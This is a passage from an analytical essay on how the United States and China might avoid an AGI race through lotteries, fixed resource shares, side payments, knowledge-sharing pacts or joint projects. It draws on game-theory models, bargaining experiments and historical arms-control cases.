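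Sacrifices are better evidence of what governments value, but the ones on record have several explanations. American restrictions on chip exports cost American firms sales in China. A government that enjoyed its rival's losses would accept that, but so would one that only feared Chinese military power. China's apparent reluctance to race for superintelligence suggests that it does not value first place above everything else, although a country that expects to lose a race also has reason to look uninterested. If inspectors could guarantee that neither country was ahead, refusing parity would be stronger evidence that a government wanted primacy, because one that wanted only security would accept. No such guarantee exists, so either government can refuse parity by saying it does not trust the inspections, and an observer cannot tell whether its motive is security or primacy.

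Primacy may also be easier to share than it sounds, for the reason Sosis gives about land. "Leadership in AI" is an abstract idea, and the chips, models and factories behind it need not match it exactly. One country could lead in the most advanced models and the other in putting AI to use, and each could tell its public that it was ahead on the measure that counts. That would satisfy leaders who want the title, but not a government that wants the power to impose its will, because the two countries would find out which of them had that power.

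## Lotteries and shares fixed before the race is decided

A government that wants more from AI than first place could gain by settling the race while nobody knows who will win. It could agree with its rival to draw lots for the right to build or control the leading system, or to take turns controlling it. Or the two could fix in advance each side's share of the resources that AI will bring, whoever develops it. All of these agreements have to come early, because a country that already knows it has won has no selfish reason to share the prize or draw lots for it.

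The unlucky side gets nothing under a lottery and has to wait if the sides take turns, but a fixed share guarantees it something.

### What a fixed share is worth

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, models a race in which the United States and China start with 10 units of resources each. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both governments have logarithmic utility, meaning they value going from 1 unit to 10 as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of 10,000 units is then 4 (the number of zeros) and the utility of 1 unit is 0, so the race has an expected utility of 2. A sure 100 units also has a utility of 2, so 100 units is the certainty equivalent of the race.

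Each side would therefore accept any share above 1% of the 10,000 units rather than race. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times what the race is worth to it.

If the US has a chance p of winning, the race has a utility of 4p for the US and 4(1 − p) for China, while 5,000 units have a utility of about 3.7. The US prefers the even split when 4p is below 3.7, or p is below about 0.92. China prefers it when p is above about 0.08. Outside those limits, one side is so likely to win that it would rather race than take half.

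A deal still exists outside the limits, but it becomes very lopsided. The table gives the smallest share of the 10,000 units that each side would accept, and the gain left to divide after both receive that minimum.

| US chance of winning | Smallest share for the US | Smallest share for China | Gain left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 39.8% | 0.03% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 63.1% | 0.02% | 36.9% |
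| 99% | 91.2% | 0.01% | 8.8% |

The gain shrinks because each extra percentage point of confidence raises the leader's minimum by about 10%, while the laggard's minimum is already so low that it can barely fall further. When the American chance rises from 90% to 95%, the American minimum rises by over 2,300 units and the Chinese minimum falls by less than one.

Forethought proves that in this model the expected gain never grows with time, whatever the starting odds, so a laggard can't expect to increase it by waiting for the odds to move back towards even. Suppose the US now has an 80% chance of winning, and next month's news will move it to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. (The average has to stay at 80%, because if both sides expected the odds to rise, they would already have raised their estimates.) The gain available today is about 8,400 units. It would be about 9,350 at 70%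 and about 6,000 at 90%, which averages roughly 7,700. Waiting therefore reduces the two sides' combined expected gain by about 700 units.

The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always divided the gain equally, the US would get about 5,790 units today, but it would value the gamble on next month's terms at about 6,090. China would get about 4,210 today and values waiting at only about 3,760. China could offer the US 6,150 units to settle now and keep 3,850, and both would do better than by waiting. A laggard that understands its position should therefore press for an early agreement and expect to accept less than half of the gain to get it.

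### Shares against lotteries

Racing uses up and destroys nothing in Forethought's example, so a lottery with the same odds and outcomes would be worth 100 units, the same as racing. Powell's lottery is better than war only because it avoids war's destruction. If racing destroyed a fifth of what each side ended up with, the race would be worth 80 units and the lottery 100, while the even split would still be worth 5,000. Risk-averse states prefer a fixed share because a lottery only prevents the contest from using up or destroying resources, and most of what they dislike about the contest is the chance of losing it.

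The result changes if utility is linear, meaning each extra unit is worth as much as the last. An even race is then worth 5,000.5 units to each side, or 10,001 in total. That is slightly more than the 10,000 they could split, because the loser keeps its one unit on top of the winner's 10,000. Sharing the risk brings no gain. A deal can still help by avoiding the cost of racing, as in Fearon's $100 game, but a lottery would avoid it equally well.

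The two governments might also differ in how much they fear defeat. If the US had linear utility and China had logarithmic utility, an even race without costs would be worth about 5,000 units to the US and 100 to China. Any deal that gave the US between 50% and 99% of the total would then satisfy both. The country that fears defeat less has the stronger bargaining position, so both governments have a reason to hide their fear.

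Logarithmic utility also allows a deal when both sides are overconfident. If each side believed it had a 90% chance of winning, each would demand about 3,980 units, and the 10,000 available would cover both demands. Either side would reject an even split if it put its own chance of winning above about 92%. With linear utility and no racing costs, the sides cannot agree if their estimates of their own chances add up to even slightly more than 100%.

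Much therefore depends on how governments value resources, and Forethought assumes logarithmic utility. That is plausible for income, since a country that is already rich gains less from another trillion dollars. It is less plausible for power, and wrong for a government that wants to be first, which may see half of the resources as a failure. The result also depends on the assumption that the loser keeps only one unit. If the loser kept 1,000 units, an even split of the 11,000 would satisfy both governments only if each had between about a 26% and a 74% chance of winning. Governments therefore gain most from insurance if they expect losing to mean total defeat, and much less if they doubt that there is a single prize.

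Even a modest promise to share would secure much of the benefit. If the winner agreed to give the loser a tenth of its 10,000 units, each side would face an even chance of 9,000 or 1,001. With logarithmic utility, each side would value that gamble at about 3,000 units, thirty times as much as the race.

This matters because governments might regret a larger commitment. Forethought worries that people would sign away enormous resources before they understood their value, and gives the example of Russia in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with most of it. One safeguard Forethought proposes is a cap, perhaps 10%, on the share of their future resources that individuals can stake. Two governments could adopt a similar limit and, on these numbers, lose little.

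### Coin tosses in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people will settle for a coin toss when they could fight over an indivisible prize. For *When Parity Promotes Peace* (2014), Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields recruited 180 students at a private American university. Pairs of students competed over 30 rounds for a prize of 100 francs, a laboratory currency, worth $4. Both players paid their bids whether they won or lost, and a higher bid bought more lottery tickets and so a better chance of winning. One player in each pair was stronger and got more tickets for each franc. In half of the sessions, the players could first agree to a fair coin toss, which the computer enforced.

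In one version the stronger player got 1.5 times as many tickets per franc. If both bid as theory predicts, the contest is worth 36 francs to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker one. The toss is worth 50 to each, so both should choose it. In the other version the stronger player got four times as many tickets per franc. This makes the contest worth 64 francs to that player and 4 to the other, so the stronger player should always refuse the toss. In theory, a player who is more than about 2.4 times as strong as the other should refuse a fair coin toss.

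The students fought in 40% of rounds when their strengths were similar and in 63% when they were very unequal. Theory predicted 0% and 100%. Usually they fought because the stronger player refused the coin toss. In *Parity Promotes Peace* (2014), an earlier draft of the paper, Kimbrough and colleagues report that stronger players refused it 33% of the time in similar pairs and 60% of the time in unequal ones, while weaker players refused it 13% and 6% of the time. With the coin, both kinds of pair kept about 76 of the 100 francs on average, compared with 45 (similar strength) and 55 (unequal strength) in sessions without it.

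Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that some players made mistakes, which could only push the rates away from 0% and 100%. Choosing wrongly also cost the stronger player only 14 francs, or 56 cents, on average. In the unequal pairs, a fair coin was a poor offer to the stronger player. A coin that gave that player between a 64% and a 96% chance would have suited both players, but the experiment did not include one.

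In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) tested coin tosses without enforcement. They paired 198 students of equal strength, who kept the same partner for 30 rounds and competed for a prize worth $1. After a toss, either player could reject the result and force a contest, which in theory was worth 25 francs to each player. Accepting a lost toss was worth nothing, so a player interested only in money should always have rejected it. For some pairs, the computer tossed the coin in every round. Others could choose whether to have a toss, and in one group each player had to pay 5 francs for it. The table leaves out the first four rounds and the last, as the original analysis did.

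| | Toss in every round | Optional and free | Optional, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds with a toss** | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| **Losers who accepted the result** | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| **Rounds without a contest** | 54% | 41% | 20% |

Losers usually accepted the result in every group, and did so most often when both players had paid for the toss. Kimbrough and colleagues think the payment worked as a signal, because a player who meant to reject a loss would be less likely to pay. But the fee also kept so many pairs from using the toss that there was more fighting overall. Five of the pairs that never paid for a toss each still kept more than 90 of the 100 francs, because both players bid very little.

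### From students to states

Repetition probably explains much of this restraint. Suppose a player has just lost a toss and n rounds remain after this one. If both players keep accepting results, the loser can expect 0 now and 50 in each later round. If refusing now means a contest in every round, the loser can expect 25 each time, so accepting is better whenever n is more than one. In theory this cooperation unravels from the end, since nobody should accept a loss in the last round and everybody can foresee that. The students cooperated anyway, perhaps because they valued a reputation for it. But a draw for AGI might be the only one, whereas the students, and the Mafia families who drew lots for construction contracts, knew there would be another. The closest parallel to a single draw is the last round of the experiment, which Kimbrough and colleagues excluded because behaviour changed towards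 the end.

The stakes are also hard to compare. A student who accepts a lost toss gives up about 25 cents on average, while a government might be giving up its security, which would make it less willing to accept a loss. But a government would also have more reason to avoid the contest, since it could end in war or a catastrophic accident. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. They also used a prize that did not make its winner stronger in the next round. We can therefore infer almost nothing about Washington and Beijing from the actual rates of acceptance. The first experiment's pattern, in which the stronger side is the one to refuse an even chance, is more likely to carry over, because it follows from each side's alternatives and not from anything particular to students.

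Ancient Greek states may have settled disputes by something like a lottery. City-states consulted the oracle at Delphi on political matters and often followed its advice, and Kimbrough and colleagues treat the oracle as a random device. They argue that such an oracle could work only while no city was much stronger than the rest, and note that by the third century BCE visitors consulted it mainly on religious and personal matters. However, the disputes they describe between Athens and Sparta are hypothetical. The Greeks also believed that the god Apollo was speaking, which gave them a reason to obey that states racing for advanced AI would not have.

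### What the loser of a draw would have to accept

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagine two countries that draw lots for an indivisible holy site instead of fighting over it. Like Powell, they treat the loser's temptation to reject the result as a commitment problem. In an appendix, they list a separate cause of conflict, in which rivals want something indivisible and have no way to randomise. This cause can hardly matter between states, because even governments that distrust each other could each submit a sealed number and let the sum decide the winner. They may still have no way to make the result binding.

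A country that lost the draw for a holy site would withdraw its soldiers, and everyone could see whether it had. A country that lost a draw for AGI would have to stop training models above some agreed size for as long as the winner wanted to keep its place, which could mean forever. It would also have to refrain from stealing the winner's models and let inspectors count its advanced chips, including those its companies rent abroad. Inspection would make the loser more vulnerable, because it would show a rival that was about to become much stronger exactly where the loser's data centres were.

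If it lost the draw, the American government would also have to halt private companies, which *Demonstrating Restraint* describes as the American actors with the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI. The paper cites evidence that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. If one American laboratory kept training in secret, Beijing would probably blame the government, whether or not officials knew.

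Suppose that cheating is worth 25 to the loser if nobody notices, as racing was in the earlier example, and that obeying is worth nothing. If inspectors catch cheating half of the time, the penalty has to exceed 25 to deter it. If they catch it one time in five, the penalty has to exceed 100, the value of the whole prize. But the loser has already given up the prize, so the penalty would have to be something else, such as a loss of trade or the threat of an attack.

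A fixed share is easier for the weaker side to accept because it can lose the share by cheating. The leader would be the side more tempted to break the agreement. With Forethought's numbers, a government that accepted a half share when the odds were even would rather race once its chance of winning passed about 92%. The agreement would then depend on whether anything could bind the winner.

### Taking turns when the first turn may be decisive

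Alternating control would also give the waiting side an expected share of the prize, provided that the first holder might hand over. Let q be the chance that the side in control hands over at the end of its turn; otherwise it keeps control for good. If turns last a year and each side values next year at 95% of this year, the waiting side can expect a fraction 0.95q/(1 + 0.95q) of the prize. If handovers are certain, that is about 49%, as in the earlier example of a territory held in alternate years. If there is no chance of a handover, it is zero, and the arrangement is a lottery over who goes first, with the winner keeping control for good.

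The waiting side does not need complete trust. If the race is worth a quarter of the prize to each side, as it was after accounting for even odds, spending and the risk of an accident, waiting is better than racing whenever q is above about 35%. The threshold is this low because the race is so wasteful in this example. If racing were cheap and safe, so that it was worth almost half the prize, waiting would be better only if the handover were nearly certain.

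There are reasons to put q low. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines a decisive strategic advantage as including the ability to keep it indefinitely, so a country that gained one in its first turn would hand over only if it chose to, and its intentions might change. Officials who signed the agreement in good faith could leave office, and those who stayed might become more ambitious as dominance came within reach. The paper calls this the type shift problem, in which a rival can correctly judge a government's intentions today and still know little about what it will want after the shift in power. The paper also casts doubt on whether AI will confer such an advantage at all, which is the best reason to put q higher.

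It is also unclear what the two sides would hand over. An army that leaves a territory can no longer use it, but a country that ends its turn with the leading system keeps its engineers and everything they have learned, and could keep a copy of the model. Checking that nobody has kept a copy is much harder than checking that soldiers have left. The turns would have to cover something only one side can use at a time, such as a large stock of chips and the electricity to run them.

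The length of a turn matters for the same reason. If the capability of the leading system doubles every year, a one-year turn leaves its holder with a system twice as capable as when it started, and the waiting side might still be able to resist. If capability doubles every month, the same turn multiplies it by about 4,000. The governments could shorten the turns to a month, but would then have to verify a complete handover twelve times a year. Alternation is therefore most practical when progress is slow enough that the first turn decides little, which is also when the two countries have the least reason to race.

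## Side payments, shared access and joint development

Taking turns would require the leader to hand its rival the leading system. A leader unwilling to do this could keep the system and offer something else, such as part of the income or access to a model. Most proposals for sharing AI between states work this way. A few would go further and put the leading system under joint control, so that neither country wins the race.

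### What a leader can give away

Income is the simplest thing to give. A government could tax its AI companies and pay another state any sum the two agree on. It could also provide services, letting foreign hospitals and factories use its AI online while the model stays on its own computers. Sharing the model is a larger gift, because a state with its own copy can run and adapt it without permission. Defensive tools, such as software that finds and repairs weaknesses in a power grid's computers, would make the recipient harder to attack.

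The leader can stop a payment or cut off an online service within a day, but it cannot take back a copied model or shared knowledge. These transfers are more reliable for the recipient but riskier for the leader, since the recipient can use them to catch up. Defensive tools carry a similar risk, because software that finds weaknesses in Chinese networks for engineers to repair could also find weaknesses in American ones.

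A leader can give all of these things and still control the leading systems, which is the part of the prize that makes a winner dangerous to the loser. It would still decide who trains the next model, who may use it and for what.

Arrangements that give other states access to advanced AI, or income from it, are usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that supporters of benefit sharing want to promote growth in poorer countries, among other aims. In a summary, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, access and profits. A state could receive all three and still have no say over the most advanced systems.

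### Offers to states that accept an American lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei calls for a coalition of democracies with military superiority. The coalition would secure its chip supply, slow its adversaries' access to chips, and offer a growing group of countries the benefits of powerful AI in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. He expects the coalition's adversaries to become so isolated that they would do better to give up the competition and accept the same bargain.

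Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) also proposes sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with a wide group of countries, including some that are not democracies. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on uses with military value. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Aschenbrenner would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for China accepting rules on safety and nonproliferation. He argues that without such an offer, a China facing certain defeat might try sabotage or a last military attempt to stop the American project.

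Both offers divide income and services but leave the leading systems with the United States and its allies. Amodei's offer requires support for promoting democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party would probably see as a threat to its rule. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference addresses that fear, but it would come just as the United States was gaining the power to break it. China would also have to give up its own AI programme, its main source of leverage if the benefits stopped. If Chinese companies can match American models within months, China may expect to get many of the benefits without a deal.

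A bigger payment might not change China's answer. In the earlier example, a side that spends $20 on a race for $100, with a one-in-ten chance of an accident, needs about a 22% chance of winning to break even. If China had a 20% chance, it would lose $2 on average by racing, so it should drop out even without a payment. If it kept racing, it would presumably be out of fear of what the United States would do after winning. Money would not remove that fear, and some Chinese officials might resent the offer, as some Iranians resented the $40 billion.

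Other work on benefit sharing is mainly about countries that are not in the race. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI development could exclude billions of people, especially outside rich countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that US–China rivalry affects who gets the benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers why the US government might share money, or monitored access to unreleased models, to win international agreements. Payments to third countries would not give China a reason to stop racing, but they could affect the race indirectly, for instance if a recipient agreed not to host data centres for a government that was breaking a limit.

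### Payments that people turn down

In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) tested whether a payment can prevent a costly contest. They recruited 104 students at a private American university to compete in pairs for 30 rounds, with a new opponent and a prize of 60 francs, worth $2, in each round. As in the coin-toss experiments, both players paid their bids, and a higher bid brought a better chance of winning. Theory predicts that each player will bid 15 francs and earn 15 on average.

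In some sessions, one player could first offer the other a payment to stay out of the contest. If the offer was binding, accepting it ended the contest and the proposer kept the rest of the prize. In theory, the proposer should offer 15 francs and the other player should accept. If the offer was not binding, the other player could take the money and compete anyway, so in theory the proposer should offer nothing.

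| | No payments | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted joint earnings (francs)** | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| **Actual joint earnings (francs)** | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |
| **Average offer (francs)** | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| **Contests avoided** | 0% | 68% | 14% |
| **Share of the gain that came from avoided contests** | – | 87% | 39% |

Without payments, the students bid so much that they lost almost the whole value of the prize. Binding offers recovered most of it, but recipients still turned down 175 of the 540 offers. They accepted about 17% of offers below 20 francs, 69% of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. The rejected offers averaged 23.3 francs, well above the 15 a contest is worth in theory and the roughly 3.5 it brought in practice. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some students enjoyed winning, while others resented a partner who had the right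 to make the offer only by chance.

Non-binding offers worked better than theory predicts. Lower bids in the contests that still took place accounted for 61% of the gain. Players who made larger offers tended to bid less, which fits the idea that an offer signals a wish to cooperate, though they may also have had less left to spend. Players in the offering role earned an average of 4.7 francs a round, compared with 0.7 when payments were impossible, but the 4.7 includes the nearly one-third of rounds in which they offered nothing. When the other player took the money and competed anyway, the player who had paid spent almost 40 francs in total (an offer of 14.9 and a bid of 24.9) for a roughly even chance of winning 60, and so could expect to lose money.

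A follow-up experiment, *Why can't we be friends?* (2014), let students earn the right to make non-binding offers by doing well in a quiz. These students made larger offers than those assigned the role at random, and their pairs were 44% more likely to avoid a contest. But when their offers failed, they bid more in the contest that followed, which offset the gain. A government that believes it has earned its lead in AI might likewise compete harder if China rejected an offer it considered generous. The comparison is loose, because winning a round did not make a student stronger in the next one, and the payment was in the same currency as the prize.

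### Paying in knowledge

Cash payments are unlikely to last in a technology race, because the leader keeps advancing while the laggard does no research. Once the laggard is no longer a threat, the leader stops paying, so a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, shows that sharing knowledge instead of cash can avoid this problem.

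In this model, two states build up basic AI knowledge. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may bring a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery that extends the leader's knowledge has a small chance of producing transformative AI, meaning any breakthrough that permanently changes the strategic situation. In every later period, the state that reached it first gains and the other loses.

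Under the proposed pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing. If the laggard starts two discoveries behind and the leader makes ten more, a laggard paid in cash would be twelve behind, while one given older discoveries would still be two behind and could still threaten to race. Both states also suffer fewer accidents, because only one is experimenting.

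Whether the pact holds depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, it works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind has a good enough chance of winning to prefer the race, while one three or more behind poses so little threat that the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears only when the stakes are high. If losing harms the laggard by 1 unit per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the pact at any distance, but the leader always refuses because it has less to fear from a race. When basic AI brings only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without being given anything. Some versions of the pact survive even if one side cannot observe whether the other is cheating.

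But the laggard still loses the race under this pact. In the example, the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. The pact therefore lasts 25 periods on average. The leader then keeps the last discovery for itself and the laggard suffers the full loss, so the pact divides only the knowledge gained along the way. Its advantage is that it does not depend on the winner's generosity, because the leader does all its sharing before it wins. However, the model assumes that the laggard keeps benefiting from what it has learned, which a hostile winner might not allow.

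Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The American and Soviet draft was meant only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and American intelligence had judged that several could build a bomb within a decade. The final text of 1968 therefore also promised them an exchange of civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Security guarantees probably explain part of this gap. Stafford and Trager also cite research that found countries receiving civilian help more likely to seek weapons. The treaty is a weak precedent for China, whose position is closer to that of the Soviet Union, which kept its nuclear weapons, than to that of the countries that agreed not to build them.

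### When both sides would suffer the disaster

In Stafford and Trager's model, the fear of accidents gives the leader a reason to pay. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, making the disaster worse does nothing to slow the race. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, which is worth V if it is safe. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise each state loses D. Deploying costs I, and the state that does not deploy gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

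Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. A state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

Suppose V is 60, π is 0.8, D is 300 and I is 10, and the follower gets none of V. Leading is worth −22 (48 − 60 − 10) and following is worth −60, so a state that expects its rival to deploy will deploy first, even though it expects a loss. If D doubles to 600, the payoffs fall to −82 and −120, and leading is still better by 38. The paper concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race merely by convincing both governments that the danger was greater than they thought.

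One of the paper's two proposed remedies is prize sharing, for example through a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The suicide region, where states deploy despite expecting a loss, disappears when the follower's share S is at least (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]. With the numbers above, that minimum is about 46% of the value.

The other remedy is private liability. Before deploying, a state or company would place money in a bond or an account outside its control, and would lose the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Because only the leader would pay, this cost does not cancel. The paper calculates that the liability has to be 2D, or 600 in the example, and acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Combining the remedies makes each of them smaller. If the follower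 gets 30% of the value, a liability of 210 is enough. The formula charges the leader only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but in the text, the leader loses the money for any uncertified deployment. Under the text's stricter rule, 120 would be enough even without sharing.

Two of the paper's propositions contain algebraic slips, but the thresholds used here follow directly from the payoffs. The assumption that the rival will deploy anyway matters more than these slips. If one state's restraint could lead the other to wait, the danger would matter again, as it does in the RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where both countries choose their pace before the race begins.

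The danger also matters if the two governments disagree about whose system is safer, but then it speeds up the race. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Leading is then worth an extra 30, a tenth of D. Even with an equal split of the value, each would prefer deploying first (−46) to letting its rival do so (−69). Sharing the income does not reassure a government that distrusts its rival's engineers. A joint project might, because both governments could see and approve the same safety tests.

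### The Baruch Plan and Intelsat

The best-known attempt to put a dangerous technology under joint control began in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. Once the system was working, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of those it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

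Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence. But the American plan for controlling atomic weapons needed the support of the Soviet government, which was already working on its own bomb. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Soviet diplomats proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then set up controls, which would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it knew whether inspectors could work freely. Moscow also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually win a vote.

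In December 1946 the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The dispute over the order of steps was a commitment problem, because each side would have been exposed during the transition. But a Soviet government that wanted the bomb regardless of the terms would have raised the same objections, so the failure does not show that a better sequence would have worked.

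Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a more successful model for an international AGI project. The United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Countries held shares and votes based mainly on how much they used the system. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, and an American company managed the satellites, but major decisions also needed support from other members. The American share fell as other countries used the system more.

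Intelsat divided the income, the service and some of the control, while the United States kept its lead in rockets. Its partners disliked depending on American rockets. When France and West Germany built the Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed to launch them only if they were not used commercially, which strengthened the European case for building the Ariane rocket. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a rival organisation, Intersputnik. Intelsat shows that allies will accept a minority share in a system that one of them dominates, but it is little evidence of whether a rival would. Its members also did not have to fear that the largest shareholder would use the satellites to disarm them.

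### Joint projects and the means to leave

A joint project would be meant to prevent either rival from winning the race alone. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have proposed that the United States and China develop AGI jointly. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a broader proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its members would share the benefits of the advanced AI it developed and ban development everywhere else in the world. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not try to explain how governments would come to accept the ban or enforce it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists MAGIC among several proposals for concrete measures, whereas many existing initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

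Partners in a joint project could each receive a copy of every system. Neither would then be ahead, but each could continue alone. Or they could build one system that worked only with both governments' consent, perhaps by giving each half of the key that unlocks the model. The country hosting the computers could still seize them and try to unlock the model without its partner. Engineers from both countries would also go home with what they had learned, so even this arrangement would spread some of the capability.

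A partner's ability to leave is dangerous only if it would gain by leaving. Suppose the two countries split the $100 prize equally, and that leaving would restart the race, which would cost each $20 and carry a one-in-ten chance of an accident. At even odds, the race would be worth $25 to each, half of what each gets by staying. A partner would leave only if it put its chance of winning above about 78%. Sharing knowledge makes such confidence less likely because it brings the two countries closer in capability. An American lead in chips could restore that confidence, so a stable project might have to share chips as well as models.

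Equal shares may not satisfy the country that starts ahead. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, racing would be worth $52 to it, slightly more than half of the prize. Racing would be worth minus $2 to China, which would have a 20% chance. The two countries could agree that the United States gets 60% of the income but that every important decision needs both governments' consent. China would in effect give up part of its income for an equal say. The United States would then leave the agreement only if its chance of winning exceeded about 89%.

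That bargain would weaken as the work neared completion. If the two countries had become equally capable, only $5 of spending remained, and the risk of an accident had passed, leaving would be worth $45 to each. China, with 40% of the income, would then do better to leave. To prevent that, the United States would have to raise China's share to at least 45%.

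## Whether a promise can bind the state that wins

Raising China's share to 45% would keep China in a joint project only while both countries still had reason to fear a race. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could take back whatever it had promised. Governments usually have some reason to keep a treaty, because breaking it damages their reputation and invites sanctions. Forethought points out that neither consequence would deter a government that could win such an advantage by breaking a treaty.

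A winner might keep its word anyway, from decency or habit. But the loser would depend on the winner's goodwill for its independence, and a government unwilling to accept that has a reason to attack before its rival gains the advantage.

### How large a shift in power leads to war

Powell worked out how far power has to shift before this reasoning leads to war. Suppose that two states divide benefits worth 1 each year. State A's chance of winning a war is p this year and p + Δ from next year on, and war destroys a fraction d of all later benefits. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If B waits, A will demand at least what it could win by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d), and B can keep at most the rest. A can also give B everything this year, but one year's benefits count for almost nothing if B is very patient. So B fights if

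(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

which simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d

Whether B fights depends on the size of the shift in power, Δ, and the share of the benefits that war would destroy, d, but not on the starting odds. B fights if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. Suppose that A's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 95%, so that Δ is 0.45. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, Δ(1 − d) is 0.36, which is greater than 0.2, so B fights. Fighting now is worth 0.40 a year to B, and waiting is worth at most 0.24. If war would destroy 60%, Δ(1 − d) is only 0.18 and B waits, because fighting now is worth 0.20 and B could keep as much as 0.62 without it. B breaks even when d is about 0.31. If war would destroy more than half of the benefits, no shift is large enough to make B fight, which seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers.

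But Powell's model assumes that war is equally destructive before and after the shift, and a decisive advantage would change that. Suppose war today would destroy 60% of the benefits, but A could soon disarm B in a war that destroyed only 5%. A could then demand about 0.90 a year (0.95 × 0.95), leaving B about 0.10. Fighting now is worth 0.20 to B, so B attacks. It would wait only if the later war would destroy more than about 16%. Nuclear weapons therefore prevent this war only if B expects them to remain an effective deterrent after the shift.

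Uncertainty about the shift makes war less likely. If war would always destroy a fifth of the benefits, B fights only if it thinks A's chance of winning is more than about 56% likely to rise. B must also care enough about the future to fight. If it valued next year's benefits at less than about 79% of this year's, it would take everything that A offered now and accept the loss later. The model also leaves out private information and gives B no option between full-scale war and doing nothing.

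### Bargaining over computing power

The model's most questionable assumption may be that A can do nothing about its own rise. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why a rising state doesn't reassure its rival by giving up some of its future strength. In Chadefaux's model, each offer covers both a share of the territory and a share of the resources that determine who would win a war. He proved that two fully informed states then never fight, however large or fast the expected shift, because a state that has given up resources today cannot use them tomorrow.

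A does not have to give up its whole gain. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, Powell's condition allows A's chance of winning to rise by 25 percentage points without a war. A could therefore accept limits that held its chance at 75%. It would still get 0.60 a year, compared with 0.40 from fighting now.

States have made bargains of this kind. In the 1760s, France's foreign minister, Choiseul, limited the rebuilt French navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War, the United States was on course to overtake the British navy, but it called a conference that led to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty's limits involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. They did not last, since Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

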